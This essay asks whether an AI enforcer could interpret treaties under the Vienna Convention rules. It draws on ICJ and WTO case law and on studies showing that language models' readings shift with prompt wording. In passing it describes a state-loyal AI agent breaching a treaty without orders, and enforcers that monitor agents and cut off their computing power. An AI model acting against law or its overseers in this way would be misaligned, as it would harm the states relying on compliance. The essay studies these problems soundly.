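# Could an AI Enforcer Interpret Treaties by the Vienna Convention Rules?

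## The Vienna rules and what it would take for a machine to apply them

A treaty is a written agreement between states that is governed by international law. States use treaties to fix borders, cut tariffs, limit weapons and protect prisoners, and a state that has joined one must perform it in good faith. What the state must do depends on what the treaty's words mean. The standard rules for interpreting them are Articles 31, 32 and 33 of another treaty, the 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*. International lawyers often call these the Vienna rules. *Treaty-Following AI* (Maas and Olasunkanmi, 2025) proposes that AI systems acting for governments should obey treaties, and one of the two routes it considers is for the systems to read those treaties by the Vienna rules. Whether that could work depends partly on the machines and partly on how much instruction the three articles contain.

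### Who decides what a treaty means

Anyone who applies a treaty must interpret it. *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (2012), a commentary edited by Dörr and Schmalenbach, opens its chapter on Article 31 with the point that applying a rule presupposes some understanding of its scope, and that no drafter can write a text that never raises doubt.

Suppose two states promise that their AI agents will not "infiltrate" the networks that run each other's power grids. One state has an agent map the other's grid network from outside, recording which machines answer and what software they run, without getting past any password. The first government says this was not infiltration, while the second says reconnaissance is how infiltration begins. Within one country, a court would settle the matter, but an international court can hear a dispute only if the states involved have consented, whether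 in the treaty, in a general declaration or for the particular case. Without that consent, each state interprets the treaty for itself. Its reading does not bind the other, which may protest, break off diplomatic relations or suspend obligations of its own in response to what it regards as a breach. A state that suspends its obligations because it misread the treaty may itself be acting unlawfully.

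Both governments remain bound by the treaty while they dispute the meaning of "infiltrate", because each consented to the text and not to the other's private understanding of it. Lawyers on both sides will argue as though the word had one correct meaning for both parties, even when nobody has the authority to declare what it is.

States guard this freedom closely. Article 66 of the Vienna Convention provides for some disputes over the invalidity, termination and suspension of treaties to go to the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, and for others to go to conciliation. It does not cover disputes over Articles 31 to 33. Even so, Algeria, Armenia and Belarus each insisted that a dispute could go to the Court only with the consent of every party to it, according to the Dutch government's treaty database (Overheid.nl, *Vienna Convention on the law of treaties*). The Netherlands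 objected to the Algerian and Belarusian reservations and declared that certain linked provisions would not apply between itself and those two states. A single multilateral treaty can therefore create different obligations for different pairs of parties. Maas and Olasunkanmi think a machine could cope with such variation as long as it knew which version applied to its own state. That is probably right, but someone would have to give the machine that information.

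### The three articles

The Vienna rules take up about a page. In outline:

- Article 31(1) is the core of the general rule. Interpreters must read a treaty "in good faith", giving its terms their "ordinary meaning" in context and in the light of the treaty's "object and purpose", which is to say the aims that an interpreter infers from it.
- Article 31(2) defines context as the whole text with its preamble and annexes, any agreement that all the parties made in connection with concluding the treaty, and any instrument that some parties made at that time and the others accepted as related to it.
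- Article 31(3) adds material that interpreters must take into account "together with the context". It covers later agreements on interpretation, later practice that "establishes the agreement of the parties", and "any relevant rules of international law" that apply between them.
- Article 31(4) gives a term a special meaning if the parties "so intended".
- Article 32 permits recourse to "supplementary means", including the preparatory work (the record of negotiation and drafting) and the circumstances in which the parties concluded the treaty. Interpreters may use these to confirm a meaning reached under Article 31. They may use them to determine the meaning only where Article 31 leaves it "ambiguous or obscure" or produces a "manifestly absurd or unreasonable" result.
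- Article 33 concerns treaties with authentic texts in several languages. Each text carries equal authority unless the parties have chosen one to prevail, and interpreters presume that terms mean the same in all of them. If a difference survives Articles 31 and 32, they adopt the meaning that "best reconciles the texts".

Article 31 is titled "General rule of interpretation", in the singular, although it contains at least half a dozen elements. Lawyers still disagree about whether the order of those elements, and the division between Articles 31 and 32, amounts to a ranking.

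### Where the rules came from and whom they bind

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, began work on the law of treaties in 1949. Four successive rapporteurs, James Brierly, Hersch Lauterpacht, Gerald Fitzmaurice and Humphrey Waldock, prepared drafts. In 1966 the Commission adopted 75 draft articles, and articles 27 to 29 became the Vienna rules. Governments negotiated the final text at a conference in Vienna that met in 1968 and again in 1969, and opened the Convention for signature on 23 May 1969. It entered into force on 27 January 1980, after thirty-five states had joined.

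The number of parties has grown slowly since. The National University of Singapore's Centre for International Law listed 116 on 6 May 2025 in *1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*. Bahrain and Iceland joined that September, according to Overheid.nl, and Seychelles followed on 29 May 2026, bringing the total to 119. The United Nations, which keeps the treaty's official records as its depositary, confirmed the Seychelles accession in a notice titled *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (2026). The United States signed on 24 April 1970 but has never ratified, and France and Norway have not signed.

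This matters less for the Vienna rules than one might expect, because courts treat them as customary international law, which binds states generally because states follow it and accept it as law. In 1999 the International Court of Justice had to interpret an 1890 treaty between Britain and Germany to decide whether an island belonged to Botswana or Namibia. Neither country was a party to the Convention, which in any case does not apply to earlier treaties, but both accepted that Article 31 reflected custom, and the Court applied it. Maas and Olasunkanmi note that the US State Department has also described the Convention as a codification of existing law. They add that American courts have sometimes given the elements of interpretation different roles from those the Convention prescribes. An American agent that learned its method from American judgments might therefore read a treaty differently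 from a foreign agent, even if both governments said they accepted the same rules.

### Two kinds of machine interpreter

Maas and Olasunkanmi begin with a problem governments face when they agree to limit what their AI systems do. Each government has to convince the other side that it is complying, but the inspections that would prove it may expose military or commercial secrets. An AI agent that is loyal to its government and indifferent to law makes this problem worse, because it might break the treaty without being told to if doing so served its government. Outsiders could not easily tell whether an official had ordered the breach.

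Their remedy is the treaty-following agent, an AI agent that obeys its state's instructions but refuses actions that would breach a designated treaty. They sketch a reasoning loop in which the agent checks a goal or planned action against the treaty before going ahead. They have in mind agents that mostly do non-legal work, such as logistics, economic planning, intelligence or military tasks, and that interpret the treaty only to regulate their own behaviour. The agents' readings would serve as an internal compliance check and would bind nobody else.

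Each state would deploy its own agents, so the power-grid treaty would have at least two machine interpreters, each working for a government with a stake in the answer. When a provision has several defensible readings, a foreign ministry's lawyers may pursue one that suits their government rather than look for the best one, as a neutral judge would. Maas and Olasunkanmi think states are unlikely to deploy agents that ignore their interests in such cases. They suggest that the parties might accept the resulting differences in interpretation if these stay minor.

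An AI enforcer, a system that decides whether conduct complies with a treaty and acts on that decision, could not be so relaxed, because it will usually be judging somebody else's conduct. In the grid example, both states might accept a single enforcer that monitors their agents and cuts off the computing power of any agent it judges to be in breach. That enforcer is supposed to serve both states, so it could not rely on a merely defensible reading that favours one of them. A treaty-following agent can also refuse to act when it is unsure, and its own government bears most of the consequences. An unsure enforcer must either penalise conduct that may be lawful or allow conduct that may be a breach, and either choice harms one of the parties.

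*Treaty-Following AI* is mostly about a state's own agents, but Maas and Olasunkanmi briefly raise two ideas that resemble an AI enforcer. They mention that a treaty could require its parties to deploy separate agents to police privately held AI systems. They also suggest that a certified third-party agent could randomly audit the legal judgments of the agents that states deploy. Their case for a state's own agent does not automatically apply to a neutral one.

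Maas and Olasunkanmi point out that the Convention lays down how to interpret a treaty without specifying who or what may do it, so its text does not expressly exclude AI systems. They argue that even if "good faith" refers to a state of mind that no machine has, this would make the rules harder for a machine to apply in full but would not disqualify it as an interpreter. The argument seems right, but it establishes very little, because the Convention also gives no interpreter authority over anyone else. A treaty-following agent doesn't need such authority, since it governs only itself, but an enforcer does, and would have to get it from the treaty it enforces or from some further agreement between the parties.

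### Decision procedures and branch points

If the parties grant that authority, they would still want to know what they had handed over. A strict standard is whether the rules form a decision procedure, a finite series of steps with stated inputs that gives the same answer whoever carries it out correctly. The Vienna Convention contains one. Under Article 84(2), the Convention enters into force for a late-joining state on the thirtieth day after that state deposits its instrument of ratification or accession. Seychelles deposited on 29 May 2026, and the United Nations accordingly gave 28 June as the date of entry into force. A machine could count the days unsupervised, and if two machines gave different dates, anyone could find the error.

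Two competent interpreters can both follow the Vienna rules and still disagree about whether an agent infiltrated a power grid by mapping it from outside. One consults ordinary usage, finds that to infiltrate is to get inside, and concludes that the mapping is lawful. The other gives more weight to the preamble, in which (let us suppose) the parties resolved to stop attacks before they start, and concludes that it is unlawful. A step at which interpreters can diverge in this way is a branch point.

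A branch point is different from a mistake. An interpreter who overlooks an annex that defines "infiltrate" has made a mistake, and a machine with better access to documents would avoid it. At a branch point, extra documents and computing power help only if they reveal something that requires one of the interpreters to choose differently, and otherwise somebody has to decide which choice to adopt.

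Courts choose between readings all the time, and dissents do not make international adjudication worthless. The majority's reading binds the parties because they accepted the court's authority beforehand. They could in principle accept an AI enforcer's authority in the same way, so the lack of a decision procedure would not by itself rule one out. But they would be agreeing to delegate a choice rather than a calculation. Maas and Olasunkanmi describe a pragmatic position in which states could stress-test an agent until they were satisfied with its readings, even if they could not confirm that it reached them by the orthodox method. That might well be enough politically, but treaty disputes tend to arise over cases the parties did not foresee and so could not have tested.

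Four tests show how near any part of the Vienna rules comes to a decision procedure.

1. Are the inputs specified? An interpreter has to know what to collect. Article 31(2) does fairly well, since it confines context to the treaty itself and to documents with a stated connection to its conclusion. "Any relevant rules of international law", by contrast, describes a class without listing its members, and the word "including" in Article 32 leaves the supplementary means open-ended.
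2. Is there a rule for weighing them? The two readings of "infiltrate" came from the same materials and differed in emphasis. Article 31(1) puts ordinary meaning, context, and object and purpose into one sentence and attaches no weights to them. Article 31(4) is firmer, because a special meaning displaces the ordinary one once an interpreter has established that the parties intended it.
3. Does the process end? A search through other international law could go on for as long as anyone cared to pay for it. Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest that an agent might consult one other legal regime at a time, picked by reasoning or at random, and stop as soon as it finds guidance. That would usually bring the search to an end. It would also let two agents that happened to start in different places stop at different answers.
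4. Do competent users agree? Reading the articles closely cannot answer this. It takes evidence of what happens when several capable interpreters apply the rules to the same dispute.

A split among judges who heard the same arguments is much stronger evidence about the rules than a clash between opposing counsel, whose clients pay them to disagree. Agreement can also mislead. If a hundred copies of one language model all conclude that the agent infiltrated the grid, the cause may be a habit from their shared training data. A model from another developer, given the same treaty and the same three articles, might conclude that the agent did not.

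## Ordinary meaning and special meaning

The interpreter who cleared the agent of infiltrating the power grid relied on the word's ordinary meaning, the usual starting point under Article 31(1). This is the meaning a term normally has, read in its context and in the light of the treaty's object and purpose. The Convention does not specify whose usage counts, at what date, or how an interpreter should establish it, so training on a large part of the world's text may not be enough for a machine to know a term's ordinary meaning.

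### Dictionaries, frequency and private intentions

A dictionary lists the senses a word can have. For "infiltrate", it may include water seeping through rock, soldiers slipping through enemy lines and spies joining an organisation. The reader still has to work out which sense a treaty about power grids uses, and whether that sense covers mapping a network from outside.

Counting how often people use a word in each sense doesn't settle its ordinary meaning either, because frequency shows which examples are typical and treaty disputes are usually about atypical ones. A newspaper search for "aircraft" would turn up mostly aeroplanes, but a treaty that closed a zone to "aircraft" would ordinarily close it to hot-air balloons too.

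When the International Law Commission drafted the Vienna rules, it presumed that the text is the authentic expression of what the parties intended. The ordinary meaning of a term is therefore not whatever one party privately had in mind. A private intention matters only if the other party shared it, in which case Article 31(4), on special meanings, usually applies.

### Whose usage, and at what date

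American judges often ask how an ordinary member of the public would understand a law. Chief Justice John Roberts once suggested from the bench that the most useful approach might be to poll a hundred ordinary English speakers. This makes some sense for statutes, which the public has to obey, but officials and specialists write treaties, mostly for governments. A network-security engineer who distinguishes "reconnaissance" from "intrusion" might clear the grid agent at once, while an intelligence officer might regard mapping the target as the first stage of infiltrating it. Both readings reflect normal usage in professions the treaty concerns, and Article 31 doesn't specify which should prevail.

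The date can matter just as much. In *Rights of Nationals of the United States of America in Morocco* (1952), the International Court of Justice interpreted "dispute" in an 1836 treaty. It looked at how people used the word when the treaty was made, and found that it then covered both criminal and civil cases. In *Navigational and Related Rights* (2009), the Court interpreted an 1858 treaty that let Costa Rica navigate the San Juan River for purposes of "comercio". Nicaragua argued that this meant trade in goods. The Court held that "comercio" also covered carrying tourists, because the parties had used a generic term in a treaty of unlimited duration and so must have expected its meaning to change.

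The two judgments are compatible, because the later one is based on what the parties presumably expected in 1858. A machine could apply the resulting test, which is to use a term's current meaning if the term is generic and the treaty is meant to last. Deciding whether a term is generic is harder. "Infiltrate" in a treaty on AI agents might be a general word whose meaning should change with technology, or it might refer only to the kinds of attack that both governments knew about when they signed.

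### The main channel of the Chobe

Even after an interpreter has decided which readers' understanding of a word counts, and at what date, it may be unclear which facts decide whether the word applies. This was the difficulty in *Kasikili/Sedudu Island*, the 1999 case between Botswana and Namibia over an island in the Chobe River. The 1890 treaty ran the boundary along the centre of the river's "main channel", but the river divides around the island. The island belonged to Botswana if the main channel was the northern one, and to Namibia if it was the southern one.

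The phrase was easy to understand, but the two governments disagreed about what makes a channel the main one. Namibia favoured the channel that carried most of the year's water. It argued that width and depth were poor guides because the river's level varies so much. The Court declined to rely on any single criterion and consulted hydrological reference works. One described the main channel as the widest and deepest, and in particular the one with the greatest flow. Another described it as the middle, deepest or most navigable channel.

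The judges then went through the criteria and found the northern channel deeper, wider and easier to navigate. They could not reconcile the two sides' figures for flow, because the parties disagreed about where the channels began and ended. Namibia's case depended heavily on the floods. The Court decided to compare the channels at low water, reasoning that in flood the island disappears under what looks like a lake and nobody can tell one channel from the other. It voted eleven to four to put the boundary in the northern channel and give the island to Botswana.

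The Court said its conclusion followed from the ordinary meaning of the treaty's terms. Judge Rosalyn Higgins voted with the majority but rejected that description. In her declaration she wrote that "main channel" had no ordinary meaning in either international law or hydrology. She thought the Court had really applied a rather general term from 1890 to a river that people now understand much better. She seems right, because evidence about how English speakers used "main" would not have shown whether to measure the Chobe in flood or at low water.

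The case is more encouraging for an AI enforcer than Higgins's remark suggests. The majority never had to rank depth against width, because none of the criteria it could apply favored the southern channel. A machine could do the same thing openly by listing the plausible criteria, applying each one, and reporting an answer if they all agree. If the northern channel had been deeper and the southern one wider, the machine should have reported a branch point instead. Somebody would still have to tell it that the channels should be compared at low water.

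### The dictionary in US–Gambling

The World Trade Organization's Appellate Body, which then heard appeals in trade disputes, criticised a narrower shortcut in *US–Gambling* (2005). Antigua and Barbuda had complained that the United States was shutting out its online betting companies. The United States had promised, in its list of commitments under the WTO's services agreement, to open its market in "other recreational services (except sporting)". If "sporting" covered gambling, the United States had not promised to open its betting market.

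The panel that first heard the case looked up "sporting" in a range of dictionaries. Some connected the word with gambling, but the panel concluded that its ordinary meaning did not include gambling. The Appellate Body agreed that an interpreter may start with dictionaries. But it said that because they are meant to catalogue all the meanings of a word, "common or rare, universal or specialized", they cannot necessarily resolve a hard question alone. It called equating ordinary meaning with dictionary definitions "too mechanical an approach". It also thought the panel had paid too little attention to evidence from its own search that "sporting" can refer to gambling in at least some contexts.

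The Appellate Body nevertheless reached the same result as the panel. It found the word "sporting" ambiguous even in context, so it turned to documents that negotiators had used to draw up their lists. These put gambling in a different category from sporting services. The panel had therefore reached the correct conclusion by a faulty method. Testing a machine only on whether its readings match those of tribunals would miss this kind of fault, and the same shortcut could fail in the next case. More data about usage would not have repaired the panel's reasoning. If a survey had shown that ninety-five per cent of uses of "sporting" have nothing to do with betting, the United States could have replied that the use in its list was among the other five per cent.

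### Special meaning and who must prove it

Under Article 31(4), a term has a special meaning in place of its ordinary one only if "it is established" that the parties intended it. The easiest way to establish this is to write a definition into the treaty. For example, the Vienna Convention defines "treaty" for its own purposes to cover only written agreements between states, although international lawyers also use the word for agreements with international organisations.

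If a treaty does not define a term, the party relying on a special meaning has to prove it. The leading authority, *Legal Status of Eastern Greenland* (1933), is older than the Convention. Norway argued that "Greenland" in various documents meant only the part of the island that Denmark had colonised. The Permanent Court of International Justice held that the ordinary meaning was the whole island, as shown on maps, and that a party alleging an unusual meaning must prove it, which Norway had failed to do.

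Article 31(4) is one of the more procedural parts of the Vienna rules, since it requires an interpreter to keep the ordinary meaning when there isn't enough evidence for a special one. But the interpreter must first decide which kind of meaning is being claimed. In its commentary, the International Law Commission observed that a technical sense is often apparent from the context and then becomes, in effect, the ordinary meaning. Suppose the second government in the grid dispute shows that security professionals often use "infiltration" for an entire operation, including reconnaissance. If the treaty is plainly a technical document, this could be the word's ordinary meaning, and the government would have no special burden of proof. If an interpreter treats it as a special meaning, the government must show that both parties intended it, and will probably lose. Article 31(4) also sets no standard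 of proof and does not list the evidence that counts. An AI enforcer would need instructions on both, unless the treaty's own definitions settled the meaning.

### The case for asking a language model

Lawyers in the United States have already tried using language models to find ordinary meaning in disputes over contracts and statutes. *Generative Interpretation* (Arbel and Hoffman, 2023) opens with the litigation that followed Hurricane Katrina. Tens of billions of dollars depended on whether "flood" in insurance policies covered water that had entered New Orleans because of human negligence. The federal appeals court consulted four dictionaries, an encyclopedia and two treatises before it held that the word applied whatever the cause of the flood. Critics accused the court of disguising a preference for insurers.

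Arbel and Hoffman thought that language models could do the job more cheaply and more transparently. They used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent text, with similar numbers for texts used in similar ways. They combined ten models to measure how far the policy's flood clause was from phrases naming different causes. The distances did not separate natural causes from man-made ones, which they took as support for the court. They conceded that the method was fragile and that no scientific rule sets how close two phrases must be before a meaning counts as unambiguous.

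As a check, they included floods caused by "joy" and by "deforestation". Both were farther from the clause than rainfall or storms, which they took as a sign that the method worked. The deforestation result suggests the opposite. Clearing forests can contribute to flooding, and a family whose house filled with water after loggers cleared the hillside would certainly call it a flood. The method seems to have measured how typical a cause is, which repeats the old mistake of confusing frequency with meaning. In *Generative Misinterpretation*, Sobel, Grimmelmann and Stein (2026) examined these and similar experiments and concluded that language models are not yet fit for use in judges' chambers.

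Judge Kevin Newsom of the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, used the simpler method of asking chatbots directly. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.* (2024), a contractor wanted his insurer to cover a claim over an in-ground trampoline he had installed, and the policy covered "landscaping". Newsom asked ChatGPT whether the installation was landscaping, and it answered that it could be. Later that year, in *United States v. Deleon*, he asked three chatbots ten times each what "physically restrained" means, because a robber's sentence depended on whether pointing a gun at someone physically restrains them. He described each experiment in a concurring opinion and proposed the models as an aid alongside dictionaries. He argued mainly that they can predict how ordinary people use words because their training data ranges from novels and dissertations to "gossip rags and comment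 threads".

### Why a chatbot's answer may not reflect usage

Waldon, Schneider and colleagues dispute that argument in *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?* (2025). A chatbot begins as a model trained to predict the next word in a vast body of text. Its developer then trains it further on examples of requests with good responses, and on ratings of its own answers. People write much of this later material specifically for training, and other models write some of it. It is hardly everyday language, and it can contain careless mistakes about words. In one public dataset, annotators gave a fairly high helpfulness score to an answer that offered "ring", "wing" and "king" as rhymes for "flung".

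Their more fundamental objection is that a model can use a word competently without being able to report how people use it. When somebody asks a chatbot what "landscaping" means, its answer may imitate dictionary entries and forum posts about the word's meaning rather than draw on the sentences in which people talk about landscaping. Waldon and colleagues cite experiments by Jennifer Hu and Roger Levy, who found that a model can assign a higher probability to a grammatical sentence than to its ungrammatical counterpart and still give a conflicting answer when asked which sentences are good English.

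Waldon and colleagues then showed how easily a change in wording can change a model's answer. They put Newsom's question about the trampoline to Ministral, a small open model, and got the same answer he had, that such work can be landscaping. When they added "If not, what would you call it?", the model replied that such work is not typically considered landscaping. They present this as a demonstration on one small model and acknowledge that larger models may be more consistent. Even so, a judge or government lawyer could add those words without meaning to influence the answer.

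### A larger experiment

In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2026) tested the same weakness on a much larger scale. They used 138 short scenarios, based on real insurance policies, in which a policyholder suffers a loss that the policy may or may not cover. More than 1,300 American English speakers had judged these scenarios for an earlier study, with about thirty people judging each one. The researchers put every scenario to fifteen models in nine phrasings, keeping the facts and the policy the same. Some phrasings swapped "yes or no" for "no or yes", some offered lettered options, and others asked whether the model agreed or disagreed that the loss was covered, or that it was not.

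Models reached the same conclusion under all nine phrasings in only nine of the 2,070 pairings of a model with a scenario. Three models gave the same answer to all 138 scenarios when asked the question in its plainest form, so they could hardly have been responding to the facts. Changing "do you agree that he is covered" to "do you agree that he is not covered" moved the share of "covered" verdicts by more than forty percentage points for a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, Meta's open model.

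Unanimity across nine phrasings is a strict test, and some of the phrasings contain double negatives that people also find hard. GPT-4, the strongest model in the experiment, was unanimous on only five of the 138 scenarios, but at least seven of its nine answers agreed on 125. That consistency is poor for a legal instrument but much better than the unanimity figure suggests. Across all the models, answers were unanimous in only a third of cases even after the four most troublesome phrasings were removed.

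Purushothama and colleagues also compared the models with the human respondents. Under its best phrasing, GPT-4's probabilities accounted for about 60 per cent of the variation in how many people thought a loss was covered. They predicted the majority's verdict 83 per cent of the time, against 61 per cent for always answering "covered". The 83 per cent figure is slightly inflated because the researchers used the human answers to set the cut-off between "covered" and "not covered".

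In one of the model's misses, a sculptor fills a bathtub with paint, which leaks through the floor when the tub cracks. Her policy covers a sudden flow of *water* from an internal source. Only 17 per cent of people thought she was covered, while GPT-4 strongly favoured coverage. The prompt may have contributed to this by telling the model to consider how ordinary speakers understand "internal source". A bathtub arguably is one, but most people presumably objected that paint is not water. If so, the answer depends heavily on asking about the right word, which somebody has to choose before the model begins.

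### Better models and a human standard

Defenders of the method think critics should compare the models with real interpreters instead of an ideal one. Eric Martínez used American court cases on ordinary meaning and found that GPT-4 agreed with most laypeople on 78 per cent of items, and on 83 per cent where laypeople had a clear majority view. He concluded that models can track public understanding at least as well as courts do. Purushothama and colleagues think these figures are consistent with their own, but do not think a judge should trust a tool that is wrong about a fifth of the time and gives no reliable warning when it is wrong.

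*Generative Gap Filling* (2026), which defends the use of models, cites a study that asked people and language models questions such as whether a taco is a sandwich. The typical person missed the crowd's average answer by 21 to 23 points, while GPT-4.1 missed it by 19.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 by 22.9. The models therefore predicted the average about as well as one randomly chosen person. But surveying more people improves the estimate because their individual errors partly cancel out, whereas asking the same model a thousand times would leave its systematic errors in place.

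Newer models have made progress on one of the two problems. In a follow-up that Purushothama and colleagues describe, Petersen, Purushothama and Schneider (2026) collected new human judgments on similar scenarios and tested GPT-5. When the model reasoned before answering, its answers were fairly robust to changes in phrasing but still did not match human opinion well. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and no comparable test of word meaning seems to have appeared for the models available in late 2026, so the remaining gap could now be smaller.

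The nearest recent evidence concerns judgments of reasonableness rather than ordinary meaning. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compared models with people on twenty-five questions about whether conduct was reasonable. The models' answers mostly fell within the human range, but they varied less than people's and leaned towards governments and corporations. Nobody has shown that this leaning carries over to treaties, but if it did, it could favour whichever government's conduct was under review.

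### From insurance policies to treaties

Nearly all of this research uses American English, domestic law and lay readers, which limits what it can show about treaties. If GPT-5 disagrees with Americans about what an insurance policy covers, that is weak evidence that it would misread a treaty, whose readers are officials and specialists from several countries. Perfect agreement from a later model would be equally weak evidence that it would read a treaty well. A more relevant test would ask international lawyers and technical experts from different countries to interpret unfamiliar treaty terms, in each of the treaty's languages, and compare their readings with a model's. Old treaties add another difficulty, because a model asked what "main channel" meant in 1890 might not base its answer on texts from 1890. Waldon and colleagues give the same warning about asking what a phrase meant in 1791.

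The sensitivity to phrasing carries over to treaties because it comes from the models, not from American law. In a treaty dispute, each side would want to word the question. If each government runs its own treaty-following agent, it also controls that agent's standing instructions, which the other government may never see. Two agents built on the same model could then report different ordinary meanings for "infiltrate", and each government could truthfully say that its agent had produced that reading. For a shared enforcer, the parties would at least have to agree on the model version, the settings and the wording of the questions before any dispute arose. This would stop them from trying different prompts until one produced a favourable answer, but it would not make the agreed prompt neutral.

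Waldon and colleagues think the models are better used as sparring partners that help a judge find overlooked arguments. Similarly, an enforcer could ask a model what senses "infiltrate" has among engineers, soldiers and diplomats, and what facts would matter under each, instead of asking whether the agent infiltrated the grid and acting on the reply. It could then check the agent's logs against every sense and put the question in several phrasings. If the mapping counts as infiltration under only some senses, the enforcer should not pick the most common one and cut off the agent's computing power. It would have to look at the rest of the treaty, as Article 31(1) requires in any case.

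## Context and other rules of international law

The rest of the treaty is the easiest material for a machine to collect under the Vienna rules. An enforcer can load the entire text, preamble and annexes from the official copy, and neither party can add to them without the other's agreement.

Reading a term's context closely can settle a dispute. El Salvador and Honduras asked the International Court of Justice to "determine the legal situation" of certain maritime spaces, and Honduras argued that this included drawing a boundary through them. The Court disagreed in 1992. As Aceris Law's *Context in Treaty Interpretation* (2024) explains, "determine" could by itself cover drawing a line, but its object in the sentence was the legal situation of the waters, not the waters themselves. In *Plama v. Bulgaria* (2005), an arbitral tribunal relied partly on a heading in the Energy Charter Treaty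 to conclude that a clause withdrawing an investor's substantive protections did not also withdraw the tribunal's power to hear the case. Language models ought to be good at this kind of reading because they can process a whole treaty at once.

### Companion documents and acceptance

Article 31(2) also includes two kinds of companion document, which are a less certain part of the context. The first is an agreement that all the parties made in connection with concluding the treaty. Sorel and Boré Eveno (2011), in *Article 31 General rule of interpretation*, give the example of a boundary dispute between Libya and Chad. The Court interpreted a 1955 treaty between France and Libya, and found support for its reading in a convention of good neighbourliness that those two states had concluded at the same time. A machine could identify such a document from its date, signatures and subject.

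The second category covers instruments that one or more parties made and the others accepted as related to the treaty. When the Algiers Accords ended the Iran hostage crisis in January 1981, President Jimmy Carter issued separate executive orders to transfer Iranian assets. Iran accepted them, according to Aceris Law, and the tribunal that later heard claims between the two countries used them to interpret the Accords.

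Acceptance is harder to establish when the other government did nothing. In *Pulau Ligitan and Pulau Sipadan* (2002), Indonesia claimed two islands off Borneo under an 1891 treaty between Britain and the Netherlands. The Dutch government had shown its parliament a map with a line that favoured Indonesia's case, and Britain knew about the map but did not object. The Court treated the map and its accompanying memorandum as internal Dutch documents, and refused to infer acceptance from British silence. In *Temple of Preah Vihear* (1962), however, the Court held that Thailand had accepted a French map of its border with Cambodia, after the Thai government had received the map, asked for more copies and raised no objection for decades.

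The two judgments are compatible, because French officials sent their map to the Thai government while the Dutch drew theirs for their own parliament. But Article 31(2) does not specify how much conduct amounts to acceptance. Suppose that on the day the two governments signed the power-grid treaty, the second published a statement that "infiltrate" includes reconnaissance, and the first did not reply. An enforcer could retrieve the statement in seconds, but it would then have to judge whether the first government's silence was more like Britain's or Thailand's.

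Even documents that every negotiator used may not count as context. In *US–Gambling*, the panel treated the negotiators' guides as context, but the Appellate Body reversed that finding because it saw too little evidence that WTO members had accepted the guides as an agreement about the treaty. It used them only as supplementary means under Article 32.

Maas and Olasunkanmi infer from Article 31(2) that agents would need frequent retraining, or a database they could query, to keep up with new agreements. But this problem seems to arise under Article 31(3), which covers later agreements and the rest of international law. The companion documents covered by Article 31(2) date from around the treaty's conclusion, so the parties could settle the list once and give it to the enforcer.

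### "Relevant": the *Oil Platforms* case

Article 31(3)(c) requires interpreters to consider any "relevant" rules of international law that are "applicable in the relations between the parties". Lawyers call this systemic integration. It rests on the presumption that states making a treaty do not normally intend to contradict existing law. The International Court of Justice stated a version of this presumption in 1957, as *Treaty-Following AI* notes, but the clause became prominent only after *Oil Platforms* (2003).

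US warships attacked three Iranian offshore oil complexes in October 1987 and April 1988, during the Iran–Iraq war. The United States blamed Iran for a missile that hit an American-flagged tanker and a mine that damaged an American warship. Iran sued under a 1955 treaty of friendship and commerce, whose disputes clause was the only basis it gave for the Court's jurisdiction (Ochoa-Ruiz and Salamanca-Aguado, 2018). The treaty guaranteed freedom of commerce between the two countries' territories but did not preclude measures "necessary to protect" a party's "essential security interests". The United States relied on that exception.

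The exception does not mention armed attacks or self-defence. In the judgment, reproduced by WorldCourts, the Court first cited the treaty's opening promise of "firm and enduring peace", which was hard to reconcile with permitting unlawful force. It then cited Article 31(3)(c) and held that the parties could not have meant the exception to operate "wholly independently" of the international law on the use of force. An armed attack could therefore qualify as a necessary measure only if it was lawful self-defence, and the Court found that these attacks were not. It still rejected Iran's claim because the attacks had not infringed the freedom of commerce the treaty protected. The judges approved both findings in a single vote, fourteen to two.

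Several judges in the majority disagreed with the Court's reasoning. In her separate opinion (ICJ, 2003), Judge Higgins pointed out that Article 31(3) requires interpreters to consider outside rules together with the context, which here was an economic and commercial treaty. She accused the Court of having "invoked the concept of treaty interpretation to displace the applicable law". She would have started with the words "necessary" and "essential security interests", and used general international law more modestly, to show that a necessary measure must also be proportionate.

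Higgins's approach would have changed the evidence as well as the reasoning. The Court concentrated on whether the missile and the mine amounted to armed attacks by Iran. Higgins would also have considered the war's damage to oil shipping in general, which Iran conceded had affected American security interests. An enforcer that chooses an outside rule may also be choosing which facts it will examine.

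Judge Thomas Buergenthal objected on different grounds. In his separate opinion (ICJ, 2003), he called Article 31(3)(c) "sound and undisputed in principle" but argued that it could not bring in law that the parties had not submitted to the Court's jurisdiction. Otherwise a state that accepted a court's authority over one treaty would be judged under others. Judge Kooijmans (2003), in his separate opinion, considered the security exception irrelevant to the decision on Iran's claim. Judge Nabil Elaraby thought the Court had been too timid. In his dissenting opinion (ICJ, 2003), he argued that if the attacks were unlawful, the Court had a duty to declare that the United States had acted contrary to the UN Charter.

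Buergenthal's position goes too far, because it would prevent most tribunals from using Article 31(3)(c) at all. But his worry about consent applies strongly to an AI enforcer. Two governments might let a machine decide whether an agent infiltrated a power grid and still refuse to let it decide whether one of them had used force illegally. If the machine interprets "infiltrate" in light of the law on force, it may end up deciding both questions.

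These judges easily found the law on the use of force and agreed that it bound both countries, but they disagreed about how far it could change the meaning of a clause in a commercial treaty. Article 31(3)(c) requires interpreters to take relevant rules "into account" but doesn't specify how far those rules can alter a clause, so a better way of finding the rules would not have settled the disagreement.

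### "Applicable": rules whose existence is in doubt

An outside rule must also apply between the parties as law. If the rule is in a treaty, this test is almost mechanical, because a machine can check whether each state has joined the treaty, whether it is in force and whether any reservation excludes the provision. But the clause also covers customary law and general principles of law, which have no list of member states to check.

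In *EC–Biotech* (2006), a WTO dispute, the United States, Canada and Argentina challenged the European Communities' restrictions on approving and marketing genetically modified crops. According to UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, the panel found each type of measure inconsistent with WTO rules in at least some respects. The Europeans had invoked the precautionary principle, which supports acting against serious risks before the science is certain. If it was a general principle of law, the panel might have had to take it into account. ASIL's *The WTO Panel on the EC-Biotech Dispute Releases Its Final Report* reports that the panel called the principle's status "complex" and "unsettled" and declined to decide it.

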